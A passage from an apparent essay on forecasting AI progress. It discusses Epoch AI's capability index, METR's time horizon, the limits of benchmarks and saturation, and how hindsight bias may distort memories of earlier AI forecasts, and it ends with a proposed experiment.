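where p is the score. If the old test's difficulty and slope are known, the second and third models' scores on it put them at about 110 and 125. The logarithm in the formula is about −2.0 for the second model's score on the new test and −0.5 for the third's. It rises by 1.5 over 15 points of capability, so the new test has a slope of 0.1, and its difficulty must be 130. The fourth model then needs only the new test to get its 140, and the first needs only the old one to get its 90. The two become comparable without having a single test in common. One linking model would not have been enough here, because the new test has two unknowns.

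The linking models should also have mid-range scores on both tests. Epoch AI assumes that a benchmark's random error is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%, but the curve relating capability to score flattens even faster, so extreme scores give less precise estimates of capability. On a test with a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points in the middle of its range, a single score of 50% leaves an error of about 4 points in the model's estimated capability. A score of 90% leaves about 7 points, and 98% leaves about 14, which is a year of progress at the recent pace.

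### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the index. They then tested a forecast that extended the trend from the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose this date as the worst case because it came just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

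Later figures suggest that "slightly" may be an understatement. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models had started almost five points higher and gained 14 a year. Extended to August 2025, the non-reasoning line reaches about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. This comparison differs from the original test because the line is based on a different set of models and leaves out everything before 2023. Still, a miss of 12 points equals ten months of progress at the reasoning models' pace. Joining the benchmarks gave forecasters a longer series to extrapolate, but they couldn't use it to foresee an invention, just as they couldn't foresee Minerva from the MATH scores of 2021.

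Estimates of how much progress has sped up, and when, depend on the analysis. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, with the pace rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to early data and checked the predictions against later data, repeating the test with one more observation each time. On the index, METR's time horizon and a scale made from mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Several curves that bend upwards fitted almost as well. A forecaster who chooses among these curves by past fit alone could reach very different predictions for 2030.

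The September analysis also allows a small test of a real forecast. Its line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by then, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. That could be the start of another acceleration, but even if the trend continues unchanged, one new record in twenty should land above such an interval.

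Ho and colleagues tested how reliably their method can detect an acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

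### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon rests on a similar curve, but METR gets the difficulty of its tasks by timing people. It gathers software tasks that can be graded automatically, records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each, and runs AI models on them repeatedly. For each model it then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

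where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula is the index's own, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty.

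METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so it can add new tasks without first comparing AI scores on old and new ones. A task that takes people four hours is placed at four hours on the scale, whether or not any model has tried it. This gives the scale a considerable advantage over the index when researchers replace a test. The advantage depends on new and old tasks being equally hard for AI when they take people equally long, and METR's revision in January 2026 changed the estimates for existing models.

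Models that score higher on the combined capability scale also tend to have longer METR time horizons. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had tested to fit a formula that converts capability scores into time horizons, then tested it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in those models' time horizons. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than assuming the average for every model, even though it consists of software tasks like METR's. A combined scale therefore appears to contain information that most single benchmarks lack.

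When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the rise from GPT-5's score of 150 to 174 represents nearly five doublings, which would make the time horizon about 28 times as long. METR can't check this because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The formula shows why the estimates became unreliable. If a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the collection has few longer ones, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies outside the data. Its time horizon would be 16 hours with a β of 2, 32 hours with a β of 1, and 128 hours with a β of 0.5. Only testing the model on longer tasks could show which is right. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covered more than three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is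 over a year of progress.

### What a point is worth

The most common complaint about the index is that its points don't mean anything. A manager can make some sense of a time horizon of two hours, but not of a score of 160. Epoch AI agrees that scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. It also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index score into an expected percentage score on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps that people remember, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They admit that intuitions about such a jump are vague, and that nobody knows what a system two jumps further on would be able to do.

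Uneven units are a bigger problem for forecasters than units with no meaning of their own. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the curve chosen to relate capability to benchmark scores. If the upper part of the scale were stretched and the benchmark curves adjusted to match, the index would fit every score equally well and rank the models in the same order, but it would show a different pace of progress. The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 therefore needs support from outside the index. METR's time horizon provides some, since it also sped up and its unit is the time people take to complete tasks. But its growth follows a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, and using that scale is also a choice about which steps count as equal.

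The scale can also change. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new scores arrive, so a model's number can change even if its own results have not. It also says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model a score of 166. By November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed it at 169. Three points are about eleven weeks of progress, and a question on whether any model would reach 168 could have resolved differently on the two dates. Forecasters can guard against a change in the two reference models by stating their predictions relative to them. A score of 174, for instance, is 2.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. This doesn't guard against changes from new data, so a careful question would name the date of the table used to resolve it.

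### One ability or several

The index gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues write that one number can't really capture AI abilities, but they wanted to see whether the simplest assumption would work, and judged that it did. On average, their fitted curves explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The index's errors follow a pattern, however. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data. Its main component matched the index, and its second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

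Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, presents evidence that AI models' benchmark scores may be coming to depend less on a single general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor that typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer applied the same statistics to 19 AI models on five benchmarks and found that one factor explained 90%. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. He suggests that AI systems are becoming specialists.

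That conclusion rests on only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, and Krakauer says the later result can't be confirmed statistically. The correlation may also have weakened because the best models were close to the ceiling on most of the four tests by late 2024. The tests were MMLU, MATH and two others of similar age. When scores barely differ, they can't correlate strongly because the remaining differences are mostly noise. Krakauer points out that the high figure of 90% is also flawed, because if early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, all the tests will correlate even if the abilities behind them have little to do with each other.

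In recent results, overall scores hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores represents about five months of progress. The software engineering score is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI will take over a particular kind of programming, while the overall index is a reasonable summary of whether AI in general is moving faster than last year.

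### Choosing the tests and trusting the scores

The choice of benchmarks also influences the trend. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also show that the weights can be arbitrary. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even with the same questions.

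The choice of benchmarks could affect whether progress appears to have accelerated. Of the four measures in the April 2026 report, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. The acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to grade. WeirdML's history may also be too short to show a change, since it covers only about a year of models released before the first reasoning models.

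The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks, which forecasters care about most. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests, because most models are still at the bottom of the curve, where scores change little with capability. As better models take a test, its estimated difficulty can fall, and the estimated capabilities of the models that took it will shift too.

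Few models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. Few people run a 2026 model on WinoGrande, and the models of 2020 would have scored nothing on FrontierMath. A common scale therefore has to connect the two through a chain of overlapping tests, and errors accumulate along it. If each of four links has an independent random error of 3 points, the two ends will typically be off by 6 points relative to each other. Epoch AI strengthened the chain by adding older benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, but it still warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

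| Model | Release | Index score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | 124.3 to 136.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none, by definition |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

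The figures come from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. The two models that anchor the scale have no interval because they define it, and every other model's interval shows its position relative to them. The rise of 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is far larger than the uncertainty, so the long-run trend is secure. The ranking of two models from the same season is often uncertain. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, within a point of Claude Fable 5, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

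Developers' reports bring a different risk, since a company can publish only the scores that make its model look good. Epoch AI acknowledges this but says it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which also publish unfavorable results. This should reduce the bias, though it can't remove it. Developers can also train specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind than the index shows.

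A constant exaggeration does little harm to a forecast of the overall trend. If every company's models score three points too high every year, the slope is still right. The slope is distorted when the exaggeration grows or shrinks, and changes of harness can have the same effect. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. On a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, the same change in score would equal nearly seven index points, or about half a year of progress. The index averages over many tests, so a change on one of them moves it much less. But if most developers adopted better harnesses in the same year, the index would rise as if the models themselves had improved.

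### The supply of harder tests

A joined scale keeps old scores usable after a benchmark saturates, but it needs new, harder tests to measure better models. People disagree about whether anyone can keep supplying these tests at a reasonable price. At the end of 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected the estimates were too high. By the middle of 2026, METR's hardest tasks were too easy for the best models.

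Pessimists can point to the cost of paying people to write tasks and of timing others as they attempt them. Suppose an organisation wants three people to attempt each of 50 tasks. One-hour tasks would take 150 hours of expert time, while 100-hour tasks would take 15,000 hours, or $1.5 million at $100 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If tasks lengthened in step with a time horizon that doubles every four months, the cost of timing people would grow eightfold each year.

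Optimists can reply that not every measure needs human timings. The index infers difficulty from AI scores alone, so it can include a test that no person has taken. There are also plenty of hard problems to use. Mathematics has thousands of unsolved problems that already exist, their solutions can't have leaked, and a computer can check some of the solutions. Epoch AI already lists *FrontierMath: Open Problems* among its benchmarks.

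Unsolved problems make a poor scale, though. Until a model solves one, every model scores zero on it, whether it came close or made no progress. Nobody knows how hard the problem is either, because everyone who has tried it has failed. A scale needs problems of many grades of difficulty, including some that the best current models solve and slightly weaker ones don't. It is easy to find a task that AI fails, but it takes a good deal of skill and testing to find two hundred that AI will begin to solve at different times over the next two years. Faster progress leaves less time for this work.

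Contests are another way to avoid saturation. When AI systems play against each other or compete to forecast the news, the difficulty rises as their opponents improve, and a chess-style rating has no maximum. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of its index, which accepts only scores between 0 and 1, but another scale could include them. The ratings depend on reliable judging. A game's winner is determined by its rules, but someone has to judge which of two essays or software designs is better, and this gets harder as both improve. Ratings also measure systems only relative to one another, so if every system doubled in ability at once, the ratings would not change unless some older systems remained in the contest.

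Test designers can also make an old test harder by restricting what a model may use, as WeirdML does by allowing only five attempts and the ARC contests do by limiting cost. This is probably the cheapest option, and it keeps the tasks unchanged. Forecasters could predict the cost of reaching 90% on a fixed test, which can keep falling long after the best score has stopped rising. But that cost measures efficiency, not what an AI system could do with a larger budget, which matters more to anyone worried about dangerous abilities.

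This evidence supports the pessimists about tests that compare AI with people on long tasks, though other sources of difficulty remain, as the optimists argue. Tests based on those sources would be better suited to continuing to rank models than to measuring how much human work AI can do.

### Without an upper bound

When a model completes a task, forecasters learn that it is at least that capable, but they need to see it fail to learn where its ability ends. Once it passes nearly every task in a benchmark, its results could fit any ability above a certain level.

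When a benchmark runs out of hard enough tasks, the first thing forecasters can no longer measure is the pace of progress. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. Suppose that all anyone knows about the best model in November is that its time horizon exceeds 16 hours. The time horizon must then have grown by at least a third in nine months, a doubling time of at most about 22 months. Before the tasks ran out, it had been doubling about every four months. The November figure is consistent with that pace continuing, slowing sharply or accelerating sharply.

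It also becomes impossible to tell which forecasts are more accurate, as it did near MMLU's ceiling. Someone who predicted 24 hours for December and someone who predicted 200 have both been right so far. Further results from the same tasks could not favour either one, so neither has any reason to revise their assumptions.

The index has this problem too. It requires a model to have four scores between 10% and 90%. This prevents wild estimates, because a perfect score fits any sufficiently high capability. But if a model scored above 90% on nearly every available test, the rule would exclude it, and the most capable model in the world would have no score. A question about the year's highest score would then resolve to the score of the best model still weak enough to measure. It would be better to count the excluded model as above every measured score and leave its exact score open until a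 harder test exists.

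## Hindsight bias and the memory of earlier forecasts

Forecasters can learn from even a clear benchmark result only if they know what they had expected. Many people who follow AI never write their expectations down and have to rely on memory. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were. It is less clear whether replacing a benchmark with a harder one makes this bias worse.

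### The Gurkhas and Nixon

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of a real but obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received false information.

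| Outcome of the war | Average probability without a reported outcome | Average probability from those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons with four different events. The reported outcome seemed more probable in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. The effect on the odds was largest for the least likely outcomes. Students also reinterpreted the evidence to fit the outcome they were given. Those told that the British had won thought it much more important that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than did those told that the Gurkhas had won.

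This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the result of a war is evidence about how such wars usually go. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. It gained 8.7 points when he asked another class to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome. Neither group could set aside what they had just learned.

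These students had made no earlier forecasts to misremember. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall or reconstruct their answers, and then to say which events had happened.

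About three quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months, though the difference is statistically borderline. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% usually remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, as expected.

The students remembered their forecasts as much more accurate than they were. According to their own later answers, 10% of the events they had called impossible took place, yet hardly any event they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth explain how this could stop people learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and so be unprepared again for the next event with a 30% chance.

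Making a forecast beforehand didn't seem to reduce the bias. It was much the same among students who had given no probabilities before the trips and had to reconstruct what they would have said.

### How large the effect is

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, distinguish three forms of the bias. Applied to a benchmark, they would be:

- distorted memory: "I said that AI would pass this test by now";
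- inevitability: "AI was bound to pass it by now";
- foreseeability: "I knew that AI would pass it by now".

A dated forecast can show that someone has misremembered what they predicted. But they could read their own forecast of 10% and still feel that the outcome had been inevitable, or that they had known it would happen.

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, and called the effect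 small. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. AI forecasts are about real events, so the average may overstate the effect on them.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. These two failures are a reason not to treat Fischhoff's exact numbers as constants, though they don't outweigh the many other studies of the bias.

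Even a modest shift in a remembered forecast matters when the original probability was low. Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. If Christiano had relied on memory, and the odds he remembered had doubled, as the odds did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, he would have recalled about 15%. Almost all of his difference from Yudkowsky would have disappeared. This couldn't happen because both forecasts were in writing.

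Expertise doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from experts for almost 20 years. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given to events that later happened. Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the same book, says they thought they had been more confident of these events than they were.

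Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds after a surprise with how much their own earlier statements implied they should. Those who drew on many different ideas, whom he called foxes, made 59% of the implied change, while hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea, made 19%. This failing is separate from bad memory, since an expert can remember a forecast perfectly and still refuse to revise the belief behind it.

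### What a harder successor might add

Hindsight bias would affect memories of AI forecasts even if nobody ever replaced a benchmark. For replacements to be harmful in this way, they have to add something. Suppose a forecaster recorded a probability f that AI would reach 80% on a test by a certain date. AI does so, and researchers publish a successor on which the best system scores 1%. The forecaster later recalls having given a probability r. The hypothesis makes two claims:

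1. The error in memory, r − f, is larger on average among people who have seen the successor's low scores than among people who know only that AI passed the old test.
2. Because they remember being less surprised, the people who saw the low scores revise their later forecasts too little.

The first claim is plausible because almost any test looks easy next to one that AI can't do at all. Researchers who introduce a new benchmark also tend to explain what was wrong with the old one, as WinoGrande's designers did when they described the word associations in Winograd schemas. According to Roese and Vohs, the better people can explain an outcome, the more inevitable it seems. Surprising outcomes can produce especially strong hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation for them.

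Some evidence from outside AI supports the second claim. Roese and Vohs describe a horse-racing experiment in which researchers induced hindsight bias in people, who then became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. They also cite a finding that investment bankers with more hindsight bias earn less, though that correlation could have other causes.

But people may also remember that an event surprised them. Nixon's trips were known for how little came of them, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that this helped students remember what they had wrongly expected. In one class, about 60% of the students mostly recalled giving events that had not happened a higher probability than they actually had, the opposite of hindsight bias. People could likewise remember their surprise when a famous benchmark was saturated. Announcements of its successors may help if they remind readers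 how quickly that happened.

A low score on the successor could shift memory in either direction. A score of 1% can mean that the new test is very hard or that AI is still weak. People who conclude that the new test is very hard may decide that the old one was easy, while those who conclude that AI is still weak may wonder how such a weak system ever passed the old test, and remember the pass as more surprising than they found it at the time. The launch scores of the ARC-AGI series could be interpreted both ways.

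Motives could also strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a failure protect their self-esteem by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew. A professional forecaster with a reputation at stake may therefore exaggerate how surprising a result was. Someone who only reads about AI has more reason to claim foresight, so the hypothesis is more plausible for them.

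### Four explanations for one remark

A forecaster might give AI a 10% chance of passing a test by a certain date, then say that the test was never very hard once AI has passed it in time and a new test has replaced it. Hindsight bias is only one possible reason for this remark.

| Explanation | What has changed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | the person's memory of the forecast | the person recalls well over 10%, and people who haven't heard the result make smaller errors |
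| AI effect | what the person counts as intelligence | the person dismisses the ability once a machine has it, without evidence of a flaw in the test |
| Selection of unsolved items | which questions AI faces | the same AI scores much higher on new questions of the same kind that nobody has filtered |
| Honest reappraisal of a proxy | the estimated chance of passing without the ability | the person cites a specific flaw, applies it to every system and still recalls 10% |

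All four can be true at once. Selection does not require any psychological error, since even a reader with a perfect memory would see 90% on the old test next to 1% on the new one. It would be a mistake to infer from these two scores that the old test had always been easy.

A record of the forecast distinguishes hindsight bias from the other three, but it can't distinguish the AI effect from honest reappraisal. An experimenter could distinguish those two by describing the same flaw in a test to everyone, then telling half of them that a machine had passed and the other half that it had failed. People who reappraise honestly should lose trust in the test in both cases, and somewhat more after a pass, as Bayes' rule allows. People showing the AI effect would consider the flaw important only if told that a machine had passed.

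People can also honestly revise their opinion of a benchmark while accurately remembering what they once expected of it. Roese and Vohs point out that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful for current decisions and future plans, but causes errors when people use it to judge what someone could have known earlier. Given new evidence, a forecaster can sensibly conclude that a test was a poor measure of reasoning. If the forecaster also claims never to have expected the test to last, a dated forecast can show whether that is true.

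### The evidence from AI forecasting

No published study appears to have tested whether successor benchmarks distort people's memories of AI forecasts, or to have measured ordinary hindsight bias in such forecasts. Until recently, researchers would have had few resolved forecasts to study. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

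The indirect evidence comes mostly from Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest. When his group released the MATH benchmark in 2021, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about this himself. He reported both reactions in 2022, after AI had done far better on MATH than forecasters expected. Someone with strong hindsight bias would have forgotten or played down such doubts, so his account is a small piece of evidence that an outcome can still seem surprising in hindsight. However, he had published his scepticism in 2021 and could quote it, so he didn't have to rely on memory alone. We don't know what the person who called the benchmark pointless later remembered.

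Steinhardt also concluded in 2022, partly from informal conversations, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than the contest's forecasters. A year later, the experts who had registered forecasts did better than the generalists, which seems to contradict him.

Hindsight bias doesn't easily explain the contradiction. In Fischhoff's third experiment, people who knew an outcome overestimated the probability that others had given it. The same error would have made Steinhardt remember his colleagues as expecting more progress than they did, yet he remembered them as too cautious. Steinhardt's own explanations, self-selection and extra effort among the registered experts, are simpler. These researchers' 2021 opinions can't settle the matter because they weren't recorded, so nobody can compare them with what the researchers now say they thought.

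One participant in the 2022 persuasion tournament took the forecasting contest's miss on MATH as a warning, which is slightly better evidence about learning. But Steinhardt had published the forecast and the result side by side that summer, so the example shows that a written record can correct later forecasts, without showing what the participant would have remembered otherwise.

Some people distinguish what they predicted from what they think now. After the MATH result, a reader of Steinhardt's review argued that forecasters in 2021 should have put the chance of an 80% score above 5%. The reader immediately added that this was hindsight and that they had made no such prediction themselves. Eli Lifland, who had posted his MATH forecast online, called it quite poor.

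Surveys also suggest that AI researchers as a group haven't ignored recent progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. Such a large change would be hard to explain if everyone had felt that they knew about the progress all along. But the medians don't show whether respondents should have changed their minds even more, or what they remembered about their earlier views.

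Almost all of this evidence comes from people who record forecasts or read those who do, and these people are the least likely to be misled by memory. If successor benchmarks do distort memory, the effect should be strongest among people who never wrote their forecasts down, but researchers have no records to check those people's memories against.

### An experiment that could settle it

Someone could test the hypothesis with methods much like those of Fischhoff and Beyth. The main difficulty is that people hear about new benchmarks from the news. To control what participants know, the organisers could build several tests and a harder successor to each, and keep the results secret until they need them. The experiment would then work as follows:

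1. About 1,200 people see sample questions and current scores for each test. They record the probability that the best AI system will reach 80% within six months. The website doesn't let them look up their answers later.
2. Six months later, the organisers run the best available systems on every test and every successor.
3. They divide the participants at random into three groups. One group learns nothing yet. Another learns the results on the old tests and reads a short article about unrelated AI research. The last group learns the same results and reads an equally long article about the successors, including the scores near zero.
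4. Everyone tries to recall their original probabilities, with a payment for accuracy.
5. All participants then learn the old results, if they haven't already, and forecast AI's score on a new test.

The group that recalls its forecasts before learning the results is necessary because people misremember forecasts even without hindsight bias. When they forget a very low or very high number, they tend to guess something closer to the middle. Fischhoff and Beyth found a slight drift of this kind in the Nixon study when they combined events that had happened with events that had not.

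The table shows an invented result for the tests that AI passed.

| Group | Average recorded forecast | Average recalled forecast | Error in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results not yet known | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Results known | 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| Results and successors' scores known | 20% | 36% | 16 points |

Ordinary hindsight bias is the error in the second row minus the error in the first:

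H = (31 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 9 points

The effect of the successor is the error in the third row minus the error in the second:

S = (36 − 20) − (31 − 20) = 5 points

If S were negative, the successor would have helped people remember their surprise.

For a single forecast with these numbers, the Brier score should be 0.64. A forecaster relying on memory would calculate 0.48 after hearing the result and 0.41 after also seeing the successor benchmark. Ordinary hindsight bias would cause most of this undeserved improvement, though the successor also had a real effect.

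The experiment needs many participants because the expected effect is small. If individual memory errors have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person is asked about one test, 400 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval for S of about 1.5 to 8.5 points. With 100 per group, the interval would be about −2 to 12 points, so the organisers couldn't rule out that the successor had no effect. Asking each person about several tests would help, but less than recruiting more people, because the same person's errors are likely to be similar across tests.

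To test the second claim, the organisers could show a random half of each group their original forecasts just before the final step. Both halves would then have the same information about AI and differ only in their knowledge of their own past forecasts. Checking whether people who saw the successor predict lower scores on the new test wouldn't be enough, because a score near zero is real information about what AI can't do and may justify lower predictions.

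Suppose the reminder raises the average prediction by 3 points among people who saw only the old results, and by 7 points among those who also saw the successor. Seeing the successor would then have lowered the second group's predictions by an extra 4 points through its effect on memory. We could check whether the higher predictions were more accurate only after AI systems took the new test.

AI Digest could try a simpler version now, since it has dated forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. It could show a random half of them the first results on FrontierCode, then ask everyone what they had predicted for SWE-bench Verified. This would be a weaker test because many respondents have already read about FrontierCode, and some will have looked up their old answers. Finding no difference between the two halves therefore wouldn't rule out that new benchmarks distort people's memories of their earlier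 forecasts.

### What helps

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to consider how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their bias but didn't eliminate it. Studies of auditing, law and political analysis have found similar benefits.

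Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three ways that events could have gone differently. People who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

They call this strategy consistently effective, but a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both findings can be right, because the meta-analysis combined many kinds of attempt, some of which probably don't work. Warning people about the bias, for example, has little effect. Still, the conflict is a reason to expect only a modest benefit from the strategy.

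A written forecast corrects memory more dependably, provided the forecaster rereads it before deciding what to learn from the result. The Nixon study gives little reason to think that making a forecast helps by itself. Written reasons also show which assumption failed, as Steinhardt's did for MATH and MMLU, and they may improve memory. Roese and Vohs report that people recall an earlier answer better when they processed it more thoroughly at the time. That finding doesn't come from AI forecasting, where most of the support for written reasons is Steinhardt's experience.

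Considering how a result could have turned out differently is meant to make it feel less inevitable, but this carries a risk for forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI. A forecaster could correctly observe that the 2022 forecast for MATH would have looked too high if Google had published its result a day later, then use this as an excuse to treat the miss as bad luck and change nothing. Forecasters can tell bad luck from a habit by grading many old forecasts together. If the misses all fall in the same direction, the forecaster probably has the wrong model of AI progress, even if each miss can be explained away.
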